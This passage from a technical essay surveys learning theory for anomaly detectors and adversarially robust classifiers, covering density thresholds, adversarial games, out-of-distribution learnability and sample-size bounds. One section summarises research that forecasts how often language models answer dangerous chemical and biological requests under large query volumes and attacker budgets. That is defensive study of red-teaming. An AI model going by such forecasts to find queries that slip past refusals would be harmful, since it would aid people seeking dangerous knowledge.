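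Their method keeps the examples whose estimated density is clearly above the threshold. It rejects every point that a ball of a given radius can cover without containing any of those examples, and accepts the rest. A larger ball fits into fewer gaps, so the accepted region grows with the radius. The method finds the largest radius at which the region still contains no example whose estimated density is clearly below the threshold, then uses a fixed fraction of that radius.

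With n examples in d dimensions and a density with p continuous derivatives, the Hausdorff distance shrinks at the larger of the rates (log n/n)^(p/(d+2p)) and (log n/n)^(2/(d+1)). This matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, in most cases where the best rate is known. Ignoring constants, reaching a distance of 0.1 with p = 1 takes about 117,000 examples in two dimensions and 31 trillion in ten. With p = 2, it takes about 190 million in ten dimensions.

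The volume where the learned and true regions disagree shrinks at the same rate, so the stronger guarantee needs no more data under these assumptions. But the guarantee depends on the assumed shape, and a planner could exploit any place where that assumption is false. Even a Hausdorff distance of zero would not exclude the cracked bearing at 55 degrees.

### Forecasting from a small test

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10^−8 would take about 300 million random tests without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 299 examples for a rate of 1%.

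Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They study language models that should refuse dangerous requests, so answering one is comparable to a false acceptance. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and each query therefore has a failure probability f. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is

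1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest f, and a small test may include none of them. To predict how high f will go, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, −log(−log f). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the top score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

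The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest f among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these experiments, f was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the highest f 72% of the time.

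They also used 1,000 queries to predict the chance of at least one failure in as many as 500,000 queries. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for forecasts based on the bell curve. The chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single query had a high f.

Another experiment varied the quality of the search as well as its length. An attacker with a fixed budget could buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a more capable one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

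These forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A planner that adapts can reach inputs that random queries almost never would, and a line fitted to random queries doesn't predict how the model will respond to those inputs. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries that arise from a system's own optimization don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough, so earlier tests may give no warning.

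## Is there always a number of examples that would be enough?

A planner that always picks the same input can have an infinite density ratio, and the formula k(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/r then gives an infinite number of examples. But some detectors have guarantees that don't depend on the density ratio, so a finite number of examples may still be enough under heavy search. A learner with unlimited data is a useful starting point, because more examples can't prevent anything a planner can still do to that learner.

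### Unlimited data against an unrestricted adversary

In the game that El-Yaniv and Nisenson study, the learner knows the ordinary distribution P exactly. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and input i has ordinary probability p_i. The learner chooses a probability r_i of rejecting input i. Its false alarm rate is the sum of p_i × r_i over all inputs and must not exceed δ. The adversary sees these choices and then picks its own probability q_i for each input.

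An adversary with no restrictions uses the input with the lowest rejection probability r_i. The false alarm rate is a weighted average of the r_i, so the lowest r_i can't be above δ, the tolerated false alarm rate. In a deterministic detector every r_i is 0 or 1, so the lowest is 0 and the adversary always passes. The learner does slightly better, and as well as it can, by ignoring the input and rejecting at random with probability δ. The adversary then passes with probability 1 − δ, which is 95% of the time if the engineers tolerate 5% false alarms.

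Setting a limit on false acceptances first doesn't help. If the engineers require that an unrestricted adversary pass no more than 5% of the time, their detector has to reject 95% of ordinary inputs.

In El-Yaniv and Nisenson's analysis, the learner may reject at most a fraction δ of ordinary users' inputs. Rejecting input i every time uses up p_i of that allowance, where p_i is the fraction of ordinary inputs that are i, and blocks a fraction q_i of the adversary's inputs. The learner therefore does best to reject inputs that the adversary uses much more often than ordinary users do. But it has to decide what to reject before the adversary chooses the q_i. When the adversary can choose any distribution, the safest plan is to reject every input with the same probability, δ.

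Most novelty detectors use their whole allowance of false rejections, δ, on the rarest inputs. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that a sophisticated intruder may have watched legitimate users and will then do common things, perhaps more consistently than the users themselves. If the intruder always uses the single most common input, a detector that rejects only rare inputs never stops it. Rejecting that one input would always stop it, and stays within the allowance if the input's ordinary probability is at most δ. Rejecting the rarest inputs is the best deterministic strategy only when the adversary has enough freedom, which roughly means that if it can favour a common input over a rarer one, it can also do the reverse.

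### An adversary that has to behave differently

An intruder may be unable to copy a user perfectly, since someone else's typing rhythm, for example, is hard to reproduce. El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore also study an adversary whose distribution Q must have a KL divergence of at least Λ from P, where the divergence is the average of log(q_i/p_i) over the adversary's own inputs. Averaging over ordinary inputs instead would be useless, because the adversary could meet any requirement by almost never using one of the ordinary inputs, and could then choose the rest of Q freely.

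With logarithms to base 2, an adversary that always uses input i has a divergence of log(1/p_i). If Λ is 3, it can always use the same input only if that input's ordinary probability is at most 1/8. If even the most common input is that rare, the requirement has no effect and the coin toss is again optimal. This is a serious limitation when there are many possible inputs. With a million equally common inputs, for example, an adversary can meet any achievable value of Λ by always using the same one.

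When some inputs are too common to use alone, the adversary's best strategy needs at most two inputs, one common and one rarer. The learner can give equally common inputs the same rejection probability, and never needs to reject a common input more often than a rarer one. If the inputs have K different ordinary probabilities, this leaves at most about K²/4 cases to check. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, then finds the rejection probabilities that stop the adversary most often when it uses its best strategy.

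The gain can be zero. In one of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's examples, sixteen inputs have an ordinary probability of 5% each and one has 20%. With δ = 20% and Λ = 3, the adversary still passes 80% of the time. It can meet the requirement by using one of the rarer inputs about 75% of the time and the common one about 25%. Ordinary users choose the rarer inputs, together, 80% of the time, so shifting rejections towards those inputs would raise the false alarm rate more than the adversary's rejection rate. At Λ = 4, the adversary would have to use a rarer input about 96% of the time, but the best detector would still let it through 76% of the time.

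El-Yaniv and Nisenson also compared the two kinds of detector on randomly generated distributions over 50 inputs, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Both did badly when Λ was small. As Λ increased, the randomized detector let through significantly fewer intruders than the deterministic one, but this advantage disappeared once Λ was large enough.

The engineers have to know Λ to use these results, and they can't learn it from ordinary examples. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest measuring it where possible. For a biometric login, a company might establish that 99.9% of people differ from any given user by a divergence of at least 10. But a planner that adapts to the detector doesn't belong to any population that engineers could measure this way. The game also assumes that the learner judges each input separately. If one adversary had to submit many inputs, the learner could look for patterns across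 them, which El-Yaniv and Nisenson expect would improve the results.

### If ordinary plans are safe

The adversary in this game wins whenever the detector accepts its input, even if an ordinary user would have sent the same one. That makes sense for a login system, which should reject a thief even if he types like the account's owner, but less sense for a pump. If every setting used in normal running is safe, a planner that copies one does no harm. The engineers need to know whether the planner can find a setting that is both accepted and harmful.

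Suppose the harmful inputs form a set B with zero probability under P, and the detector accepts every input whose density p(x) is above some λ > 0. With exact knowledge of p, the acceptance region can't contain an open pocket of harmful inputs:

1. An open pocket U has a positive volume, vol(U).
2. The density is above λ throughout U, so P(U) > λ × vol(U) > 0.
3. But U is part of B, so P(U) ≤ P(B) = 0, which is a contradiction.

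If a detector has no pockets of wrongly accepted inputs, a planner can't find one however long it searches. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's model also has no such pockets among inputs that ordinary users never send. The learner can reject all of those inputs without causing false alarms, so the analysis leaves them out.

The argument doesn't rule out a single harmful setting surrounded by safe ones, because a single point has no volume, and a planner might choose exactly that point. This can't happen if the density is continuous and every harmful setting lies inside a pocket of other harmful settings. The argument also requires the harm to show in the measurements, and the crack in the bearing at 55 degrees doesn't. If a small share η of ordinary inputs is harmful, the detector may accept harmful inputs with a total volume of up to η/λ. Raising λ reduces this volume but causes more false alarms.

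### Density depends on how engineers measure the input

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfectly known density may not identify strange inputs, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a pump's ordinary speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 100 turns per second, so every speed in that range has the same density. The power the pump draws grows roughly with the cube of its speed. If the engineers log power instead of speed, the high-speed readings spread over a wider range, and the density at 10 turns per second becomes about 100 times the density at 100. A density threshold then rejects the fastest speeds first, although the pump is running as before.

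In general, if a function f converts an old reading x into a new one, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x)/|f′(x)|.

Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density. With several measurements, the Jacobian determinant replaces |f′(x)| and measures how much f expands volume near x.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a change of coordinates that alters only one of them can make the density at every input equal to its score. Such a change could make the strangest inputs the densest. Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary input and a strange one by rotating a small neighbourhood that contains both, while leaving the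 distribution as a whole unchanged.

They also constructed an image in which nearly all pixels are black and a few are white. The few white pixels span such a narrow range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. A density threshold would not flag the white pixels, but it would flag a particular shade of dark grey that most people would hardly notice.

Some detectors instead use a typicality test, which rejects an input if its density is unusually high or low compared with that of ordinary inputs. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all inputs lie far from it. A density threshold therefore accepts the centre, where ordinary inputs almost never fall. The typicality test corrects this by rejecting the centre, but Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can mislead this test as well.

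Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume that the density is positive everywhere, so they don't contradict the pocket argument. A continuous, invertible change of coordinates can't give a positive probability to a set that had none, and harmful inputs that never occur in normal running remain outside the acceptance region. Le Lan and Dinh defend their assumption by arguing that learned density models spread some probability over the whole space, and that even slight bell-shaped noise would spread the distribution of real data in the same way. If the pump's sensors had such noise, every harmful setting would have a small positive density, and whether it was below λ would depend on the coordinates.

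Dividing the ordinary density by a second, background density removes this dependence on coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the background density is a guess about the distribution of strange inputs. The planner's choices may not match that guess, so the engineers may set the boundary in the wrong place.

### Finite samples and no known gap

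A learner with a finite sample doesn't know which inputs have zero probability. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from ordinary examples alone. To meet their standard, the algorithm's average error must approach that of the best rule in its concept class at a guaranteed rate, whatever the ordinary and OOD distributions are.

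If the two distributions may overlap, no algorithm can do this for any class that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The best way to treat an input that could come from either distribution depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the ordinary examples contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when the distributions don't overlap, learning is impossible if the class has a finite VC dimension; includes, for each input, a rule that rejects it; and places no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. A finite VC dimension makes learning from labelled examples possible in the passive setting, but here it means the class is too limited to contain a good rule for every pair of distributions.

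When there are finitely many possible inputs and the class includes the rule that accepts everything, they find that learning is possible, but only if the class contains almost every rule. Such a class gives the learner no reason to treat an unseen input like its neighbours. The learner can safely accept only inputs it has already seen, so it may need about as many examples as there are possible inputs. This is impractical for the pump with ten dials, which has 10^30 combinations.

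Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for detectors that only rank inputs from ordinary to strange, so having to choose a threshold doesn't cause the difficulty. Knowing more about the ordinary data helps. Learning can succeed if the input space is bounded, the learner knows that the ordinary distribution is one of a finite list, and some rule in the class is nearly optimal for both kinds of error, whatever the OOD distribution. The error then shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n for n examples.

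*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "enough examples". In uniform learning, the engineers can calculate a sufficient number before collecting any data. In non-uniform learning, the learner keeps drawing examples until its own stopping rule is met. It is certain to stop eventually, but nobody can give an upper limit on the number of examples in advance.

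They write about OOD inputs in general, but for a planner the OOD region can be the set of all harmful inputs. If the engineers know only that the ordinary and harmful regions don't overlap, neither kind of learning is possible. The proof compares two cases. In the first, ordinary readings fill the interval from 0 to 1. In the second, they avoid a tiny gap of width w that contains a single harmful point. The probability that M readings from the full interval all miss the gap is (1 − w)^M, which is close to 1 if w is small enough. The learner therefore can't tell the two cases apart. The gap could be anywhere, so to avoid accepting the harmful point the learner would have to reject nearly every value it hasn't seen.

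If a share α of test inputs is OOD, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such case. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepted everything would have an error of 10%.

The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when some rule in the class makes almost no mistakes. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a class of rules that each accept the whole interval except for one point, and its VC dimension is one.

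### A known gap

Suppose instead that every harmful input is more than a distance τ from every ordinary one, and the engineers know τ. The detector can then accept every input within τ of an example, so its acceptance region is a union of balls of radius τ, one around each example. El-Yaniv and Nisenson trace this type of detector to Devroye and Wise (1980), who used balls that shrink as the sample grows.

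With a fixed radius τ, the detector never accepts a harmful input, because every input it accepts is within τ of an ordinary example and no harmful input is that close. This is true for any sample, even a single example, and however hard the planner searches. More examples only reduce false alarms.

In one dimension, a single example can be enough. The pump's bearings normally run between 41 and 62 degrees. If damage begins only at 90 degrees, and temperature is the only thing that matters, the engineers can set τ to 25. The detector then needs only one ordinary reading to accept the whole normal range, because any two ordinary readings are at most 21 degrees apart.

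With more measurements, the number of examples depends on how many balls it takes to cover the ordinary region. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that this region has a diameter of at most R, and divide the space around it into small cubes. In d dimensions, a cube with sides of τ/√d has a diagonal of length τ, so one example anywhere in the cube makes the detector accept the whole cube. The number of cubes, M, is less than

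(2√d × R/τ)^d.

Not every cube needs an example. Cubes that each contain less than a share ε/M of ordinary inputs can't together contribute more than ε to the false alarm rate. Any other cube is missed by all n examples with probability at most e^(−εn/M), so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most M × e^(−εn/M). Setting this equal to δ, now the permitted chance of failure, gives

n = (M/ε) × ln(M/δ).

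In two dimensions, with R = 20τ, there are fewer than 3,200 cubes. By this formula, the engineers need about four million examples to be 99% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. They actually need fewer, because the proof uses a loose upper bound on the number of cubes.

In high dimensions, even a large reduction in the number of examples needed wouldn't be enough. Suppose ordinary inputs are evenly spread through a ball whose radius is ten times τ. In d dimensions, its volume is 10^d times that of a ball with radius τ, so covering it takes at least 10^d of the smaller balls, each centered on an example. That is 100 examples in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty. The cube formula gives about 10^45 in twenty dimensions, but even 10^20 is too many to collect. With a billion examples, the detector would still accept no harmful inputs, but it would be useless because it would accept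 at most one in 100 billion ordinary ones.

If the engineers overestimate τ even slightly, the balls may extend into the harmful region and the guarantee fails. If they halve τ to be safe, the number of balls in twenty dimensions rises by a factor of about a million. Distance, like density, depends on the coordinates, so a gap that is wide in one set of measurements may be narrow in another.

Without a limit on the diameter, the engineers can't calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Ordinary inputs might fall into any number of distant clusters, and a fixed sample could miss many of them. A learner can still succeed by first estimating how far the ordinary data extend, then sampling until it has enough examples for a region of that size.

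### A convex region

Another useful assumption is that the ordinary region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two ordinary inputs stays inside it. The detector can then accept every weighted average of its examples. This set, the convex hull, lies within the ordinary region, so the detector never accepts a harmful input. Garov and Chaudhuri derive both the hull and the union of balls from the closure rule, which accepts an input only if it is safe under every possibility consistent with the examples.

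In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the lowest example to the highest. A new ordinary reading falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability at most 2/(n + 1), so 199 examples keep the average false alarm rate at or below 1%.

In two dimensions, the hull can reject almost all ordinary inputs, however many examples it is built from. Suppose ordinary inputs come from a disc and 99% of them lie exactly on its edge. A new point on the edge is outside the hull of all the earlier points, so the detector accepts at most 1% of ordinary inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other learner can handle every convex region either.

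They exclude this case by requiring the ordinary distribution to have a density, which prevents it from placing any probability on an edge. The hull then eventually covers almost all ordinary inputs. But the engineers still can't calculate in advance how many examples would be enough, even if they know the region's diameter. Most of the ordinary inputs could lie near the corners of a polygon with so many sides that a sample of any fixed size would miss most of the corners.

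In high dimensions, the hull covers very little even when the ordinary inputs are evenly spread. Suppose they fill a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and let x₁, …, x_n be the examples. For each example, draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line segment from the origin to that example. Together, these smaller balls contain the whole hull. To see why, take a point x outside all of them. Then x·x_i < |x|² for every example x_i, where · is the dot product. Every weighted average y of the examples therefore also satisfies x·y < |x|². Since x·x = |x|², x can't be one of those averages, so it isn't in the hull.

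Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it has at most 1/2^d of the large ball's volume. The hull of n examples therefore covers at most n/2^d of the large ball. In twenty dimensions, a thousand examples cover less than 0.1% of the ordinary region. In a hundred dimensions, a billion examples cover less than 10^−21 of it. Covering half of the region in twenty dimensions takes at least 524,288 examples, and that many may not be enough. This minimum is still far below the 10^20 balls the other detector needed.

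Convexity is also a strong assumption about the world. A pump may run safely at 40 turns per second and at 60, but shake itself apart at 50, its resonant speed. The hull of the two safe speeds includes 50, and a planner that benefits from that speed will choose it.

### Smoothness, and what survives a search

Engineers who don't know of a gap or a convex region may still assume that densities change gradually. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which requires the densities at two points a distance s apart to differ by at most C × s^γ, for known constants C and γ. They show that learning is possible if either the ordinary density or the OOD density meets this condition and the two regions don't overlap. If the ordinary region also has a known maximum diameter, engineers can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. Applying the condition to the ordinary density or to the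 OOD density gives similar results in the passive setting, but very different results when a planner searches.

If the OOD density is smooth, it must be low just outside the ordinary region, because it is zero throughout that region. The learner divides the space into small cubes and accepts every cube that contains an example. Some accepted cubes may extend into the harmful region, but an OOD distribution with a smooth density rarely produces inputs in those parts of the cubes. If a planner always picks the same harmful point in an accepted cube, its inputs don't have a smooth density, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

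The density of ordinary inputs is zero wherever inputs are harmful, so if it is smooth, it is also low nearby. A cube that touches the harmful region therefore contains few ordinary examples, and the learner accepts only cubes that contain more than a set number. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of sample, no accepted cube contains a harmful input, so the planner cannot find a harmful input that the learner accepts, however long it searches.

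| What the engineers know | Can they calculate a sufficient number in advance? | Is every accepted input safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary and harmful regions don't overlap | No | No guarantee |
| There is a gap of more than τ between them | Yes, if the diameter is bounded | Yes, for every sample |
| The ordinary region is convex and has a density | Only in one dimension | Yes, for every sample |
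| The regions don't overlap and the OOD density is smooth | Yes, if the diameter is bounded | No, the risk is low only on average |
| The regions don't overlap and the ordinary density is smooth | Yes, if the diameter is bounded | Yes, with probability 1 − δ |

The volume-based rates for minimum volume sets also hold only on average, so they don't survive a search.

The density of ordinary inputs is smooth only if normal use thins out gradually before the danger begins. If operators often run a pump right up to a safety limit but never beyond it, the density drops abruptly at that limit, just where the danger begins.

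The guarantee also takes a lot of data, because the cubes have to be so small that any cube touching the harmful region holds much less ordinary probability than the cubes the learner needs to accept. Suppose the ordinary region is two-dimensional with a diameter of at most 1, and the density changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. For a false alarm rate of 10% and 99% confidence, Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses about 800 million cubes and 2.4 trillion examples. A more careful proof could probably reduce these numbers, but the cubes have to shrink further with every added dimension, and the number of examples rises even faster than for the union of balls.

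## Why does a classifier need more data to resist small changes to its inputs?

A detector that accepts only inputs close to an example stops even a planner that can submit any input, but it can need 10^20 examples in twenty dimensions. Many planners are more limited. For example, a planner may only be able to make slight changes to an input supplied by chance. Researchers have studied this case most thoroughly for image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of every class. Such a classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice.

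The classifier's robust error is the chance that some permitted small change to a random input makes it err, and its robust accuracy is one minus that chance. In much of this work, an input is a list of d numbers, and the adversary may change each number by at most ε.

### Two clouds of points

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether resisting such changes takes more examples, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Their main model has two classes, one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each input is the centre of its class plus bell-shaped noise in every coordinate, with a standard deviation σ of c × d^(1/4) for some small constant c. (Researchers have since adapted the model to novelty detectors, which see only one class.)

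One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, to get a list of weights w, and labels a new input x with the sign of w·x. The signals in w and x together contribute |θ|² = d to this score, with the correct sign. In high dimensions, most of the noise in the score comes from multiplying the noise in w by the noise in x, which gives a standard deviation of about σ²√d = c²d. If c² is 0.4, the signal is 2.5 times this standard deviation, and the label is wrong about 0.6% of the time.

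An adversary can do much better than chance by moving every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then drops by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With only one example, the weights are mostly noise, and in d dimensions their absolute values add up to roughly 0.8c × d^(5/4). In 10,000 dimensions with c² = 0.4, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 6, but changing each coordinate by only 0.2 cancels the signal.

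Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, which reduces the adversary's effect by about the same factor. The signal stays larger than that effect if n is larger than some constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1/4, a classifier that uses the average of this many examples as its weights has a robust error of at most 1%. If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

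They also prove that no learner can do much better. Any learner given fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing.

The proof assumes that θ is itself drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Let z be the best estimate of θ that can be made from n examples. Given only those examples, new inputs from the two classes are spread in the same way around z and −z. The adversary subtracts z from every input in the first class and adds z to every input in the second. Both classes are then centred on zero, and no rule learned from the examples can tell them apart.

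The adversary may do this only if no coordinate of z is larger than ε. With few examples, the estimate stays close to zero because each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that, so the attack is possible while n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d), which is on the order of ε²√d/log d.

This adversary makes the same change to every input in a class. It needs the training examples but not the learned rule, so hiding the classifier would not stop it. More data would stop it, because a robust classifier exists. A learner that knew θ exactly would have a score of about d before the attack, and the adversary could lower it by at most εd.

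### How large is the gap?

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of d = 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. For inputs with a million numbers, √d is 1,000. The theorems also contain ε² and unspecified constants, so √d alone does not give the number of examples needed.

Suppose σ = d^(1/4) and ε = 1/4. In a million dimensions, the lower bound in the proof shows that the robust error is at least 49% with two examples, but only that it is at least 0.4% with three. In 3,072 dimensions, the bound doesn't rule out learning from a single example.

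*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives an upper bound with explicit constants. 4ε²√d examples bring the robust error down to 0.1%, provided the dimension d is large enough. That is 14 examples in 3,072 dimensions and 250 in a million. In a million dimensions, robustness could therefore require anywhere from a few examples to a few hundred. The theorems establish that the data needed for robustness grows with the dimension, but they don't show that a photograph classifier needs 55 times as much data.

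### When the data are black and white

Ordinary learning in the second model in Schmidt and colleagues' paper takes as much data as in the first, but robust learning takes a very different amount. Every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Each class has a typical pattern, and the two patterns are opposites. A coordinate matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least some constant times d^(−1/4).

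One example is again enough for ordinary classification. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates matches the pattern 58% of the time. Two inputs from the same class then agree on about 5,128 coordinates on average, and two from opposite classes agree on about 4,872, with a standard deviation of about 50 in both cases. A learner that compares each new input with its one example will be wrong about 0.5% of the time.

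Schmidt and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to linear rules, which add up weighted coordinates, needs at least about ε²d/log d examples to be robust. When ε is close to τ, this is again about √d, ignoring the logarithm. No linear rule can resist changes larger than 3τ.

But the learner can first round every coordinate to +1 if it is zero or more, and to −1 otherwise. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example gives a robust error of at most 1%. The learner needs so little data because it knows what values the coordinates of an unaltered input can take.

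### The early experiments

Schmidt and colleagues then tested neural networks on three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits, which are almost black and white), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, in which a search finds a damaging change to each training image and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly.

On CIFAR-10, their network learned to resist almost every attack on its training images, but on new images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 87%. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with only a small gap between training images and new ones.

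They also trained networks on random subsets of each collection. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding step to the MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed for robustness, as the binary model predicts. The rounding step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

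These results date from 2018 and measure robustness only against the attacks available then. They also reflect the training methods of the time, and a better method might produce a more robust classifier from the same images.

### Do the extra examples need labels?

Carmon and colleagues showed that the extra examples don't need labels in the two-cloud model. Their method trains a rough classifier on a few labelled examples and uses it to predict labels for a large unlabelled set. The method then averages the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its predicted label.

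This works even though many guesses are wrong. A wrongly labelled input cancels part of the signal from a correctly labelled one, but the average still points towards θ as long as right guesses are clearly in the majority. The noise shrinks as the unlabelled set grows. In a million dimensions with ε = 1/4, using the constants in the proof, 18,000 unlabelled inputs and a single label are enough, compared with 250 labelled inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for the same kind of model.

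Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% robust accuracy, while the best comparable method reached 55.4%. When they used the same extra images without adversarial training, ordinary accuracy was 96.4% but robust accuracy was zero. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

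Irrelevant images, however, increase the amount of data needed. Carmon and colleagues analysed a case where only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class and the rest is noise. The learner then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise. If a tenth of the inputs are relevant, it needs ten times as many relevant ones, and therefore a hundred times as many inputs in total. Images from a different source can still help if they are related to the task. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings where such images improved robustness more than unlabelled images from the original source.

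### The cost over all distributions

The two clouds are one particular distribution. Learning theorists also ask how many examples are enough for any distribution, and for robust learning the answer changed in 2026. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found that some classes with a VC dimension of one cannot be robustly learned by any learner that must choose a single rule from the class (recounted in Montasser 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*). They also proved that a learner can succeed with any class of finite VC dimension if it may combine several rules, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

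Montasser's new paper and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) show that this extra data is unnecessary. If some rule in a class of VC dimension V resists every permitted change, a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/r examples are enough for a robust error of r with confidence 1 − δ. Ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

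Both methods train many rules on different random selections from the examples and take a majority vote. Each rule must classify its training examples correctly under every permitted change. An adversary facing one rule can search around each new input for that rule's mistakes, and for some classes it will keep finding them no matter how many examples the learner had. To defeat the vote, the adversary must find a single change that makes at least half of the rules misclassify the input.

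In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, a coin toss decides whether each of the m examples goes into a given selection. Their proof leaves out one example at a time and checks whether the adversary can defeat the vote on it:

1. Suppose the adversary succeeds on q of the m examples. For each of these, fix one change that works.
2. A rule can misclassify one of these changed examples only if the original was missing from its selection. If a rule errs on s of them, all s were missing, and only 2^(m−s) of the 2^m possible selections leave out all s.
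3. Because the vote failed on all q examples, a substantial share of selections must produce rules that err on at least q/5 of them.
4. A class of VC dimension V allows only about q^V patterns of errors on q inputs. If q were large, these patterns could not account for so many selections.

The count gives q ≤ 60V, regardless of m. The intervals in the pump example have a VC dimension of two, so the adversary succeeds on at most 120 examples. With 12,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most 1%.

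This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. Linear rules in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension d, so the worst-case bound is already at least about d examples. The two clouds are unusually easy to tell apart without an adversary, and requiring robustness removes most of that advantage.

The learner must also know which changes the adversary can make. The theorem allows very large changes, even turning one fault into any other, but the learner would then need a complete description of the possible faults. Engineers who had that description would have little need to learn a detector from examples. The theorem also averages over original inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. If a planner can choose the starting input too, a low robust error may be a poor guide to what the planner will find.

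### Is the obstacle data or computation?

Montasser's second theorem shows that computation can be a separate obstacle. His method repeatedly runs a procedure that finds the rule in the class with the fewest robust errors on a given sample. The number of runs it needs depends on the dual VC dimension, a related measure of the class that can be as high as 2^(V+1) − 1, or about two million when V is 20. For some classes, any learner that relies on this procedure and runs it fewer times than the dual VC dimension has at least a one in three chance of a robust error above 20%, however many examples it has. The dual VC dimension is only V for linear rules and at most a polynomial in V for many other natural classes.

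Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued in 2019 that computation might be the limiting factor in robust learning. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) make the case that the limiting factor is data. Each input in their example has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary table assigns a label to each of their 2^(d−1) possible combinations. The last coordinate has the same sign as the label but a tiny size, δ.

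A learner can classify perfectly by reading the sign of the last coordinate, but the adversary can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ. A robust learner must therefore learn the table. With 27 coordinates, the table has about 67 million entries, and a million or so examples reveal at most 1.6% of them. The learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average over all possible tables. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the examples contain no information about the missing entries.

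Filling in the table takes exponentially many examples, and processing them takes at least as much computation, so the two obstacles can occur together. This result is consistent with the 2026 theorems because a class that contains every possible table has a VC dimension of 2^(d−1), which makes the general bound exponential too.

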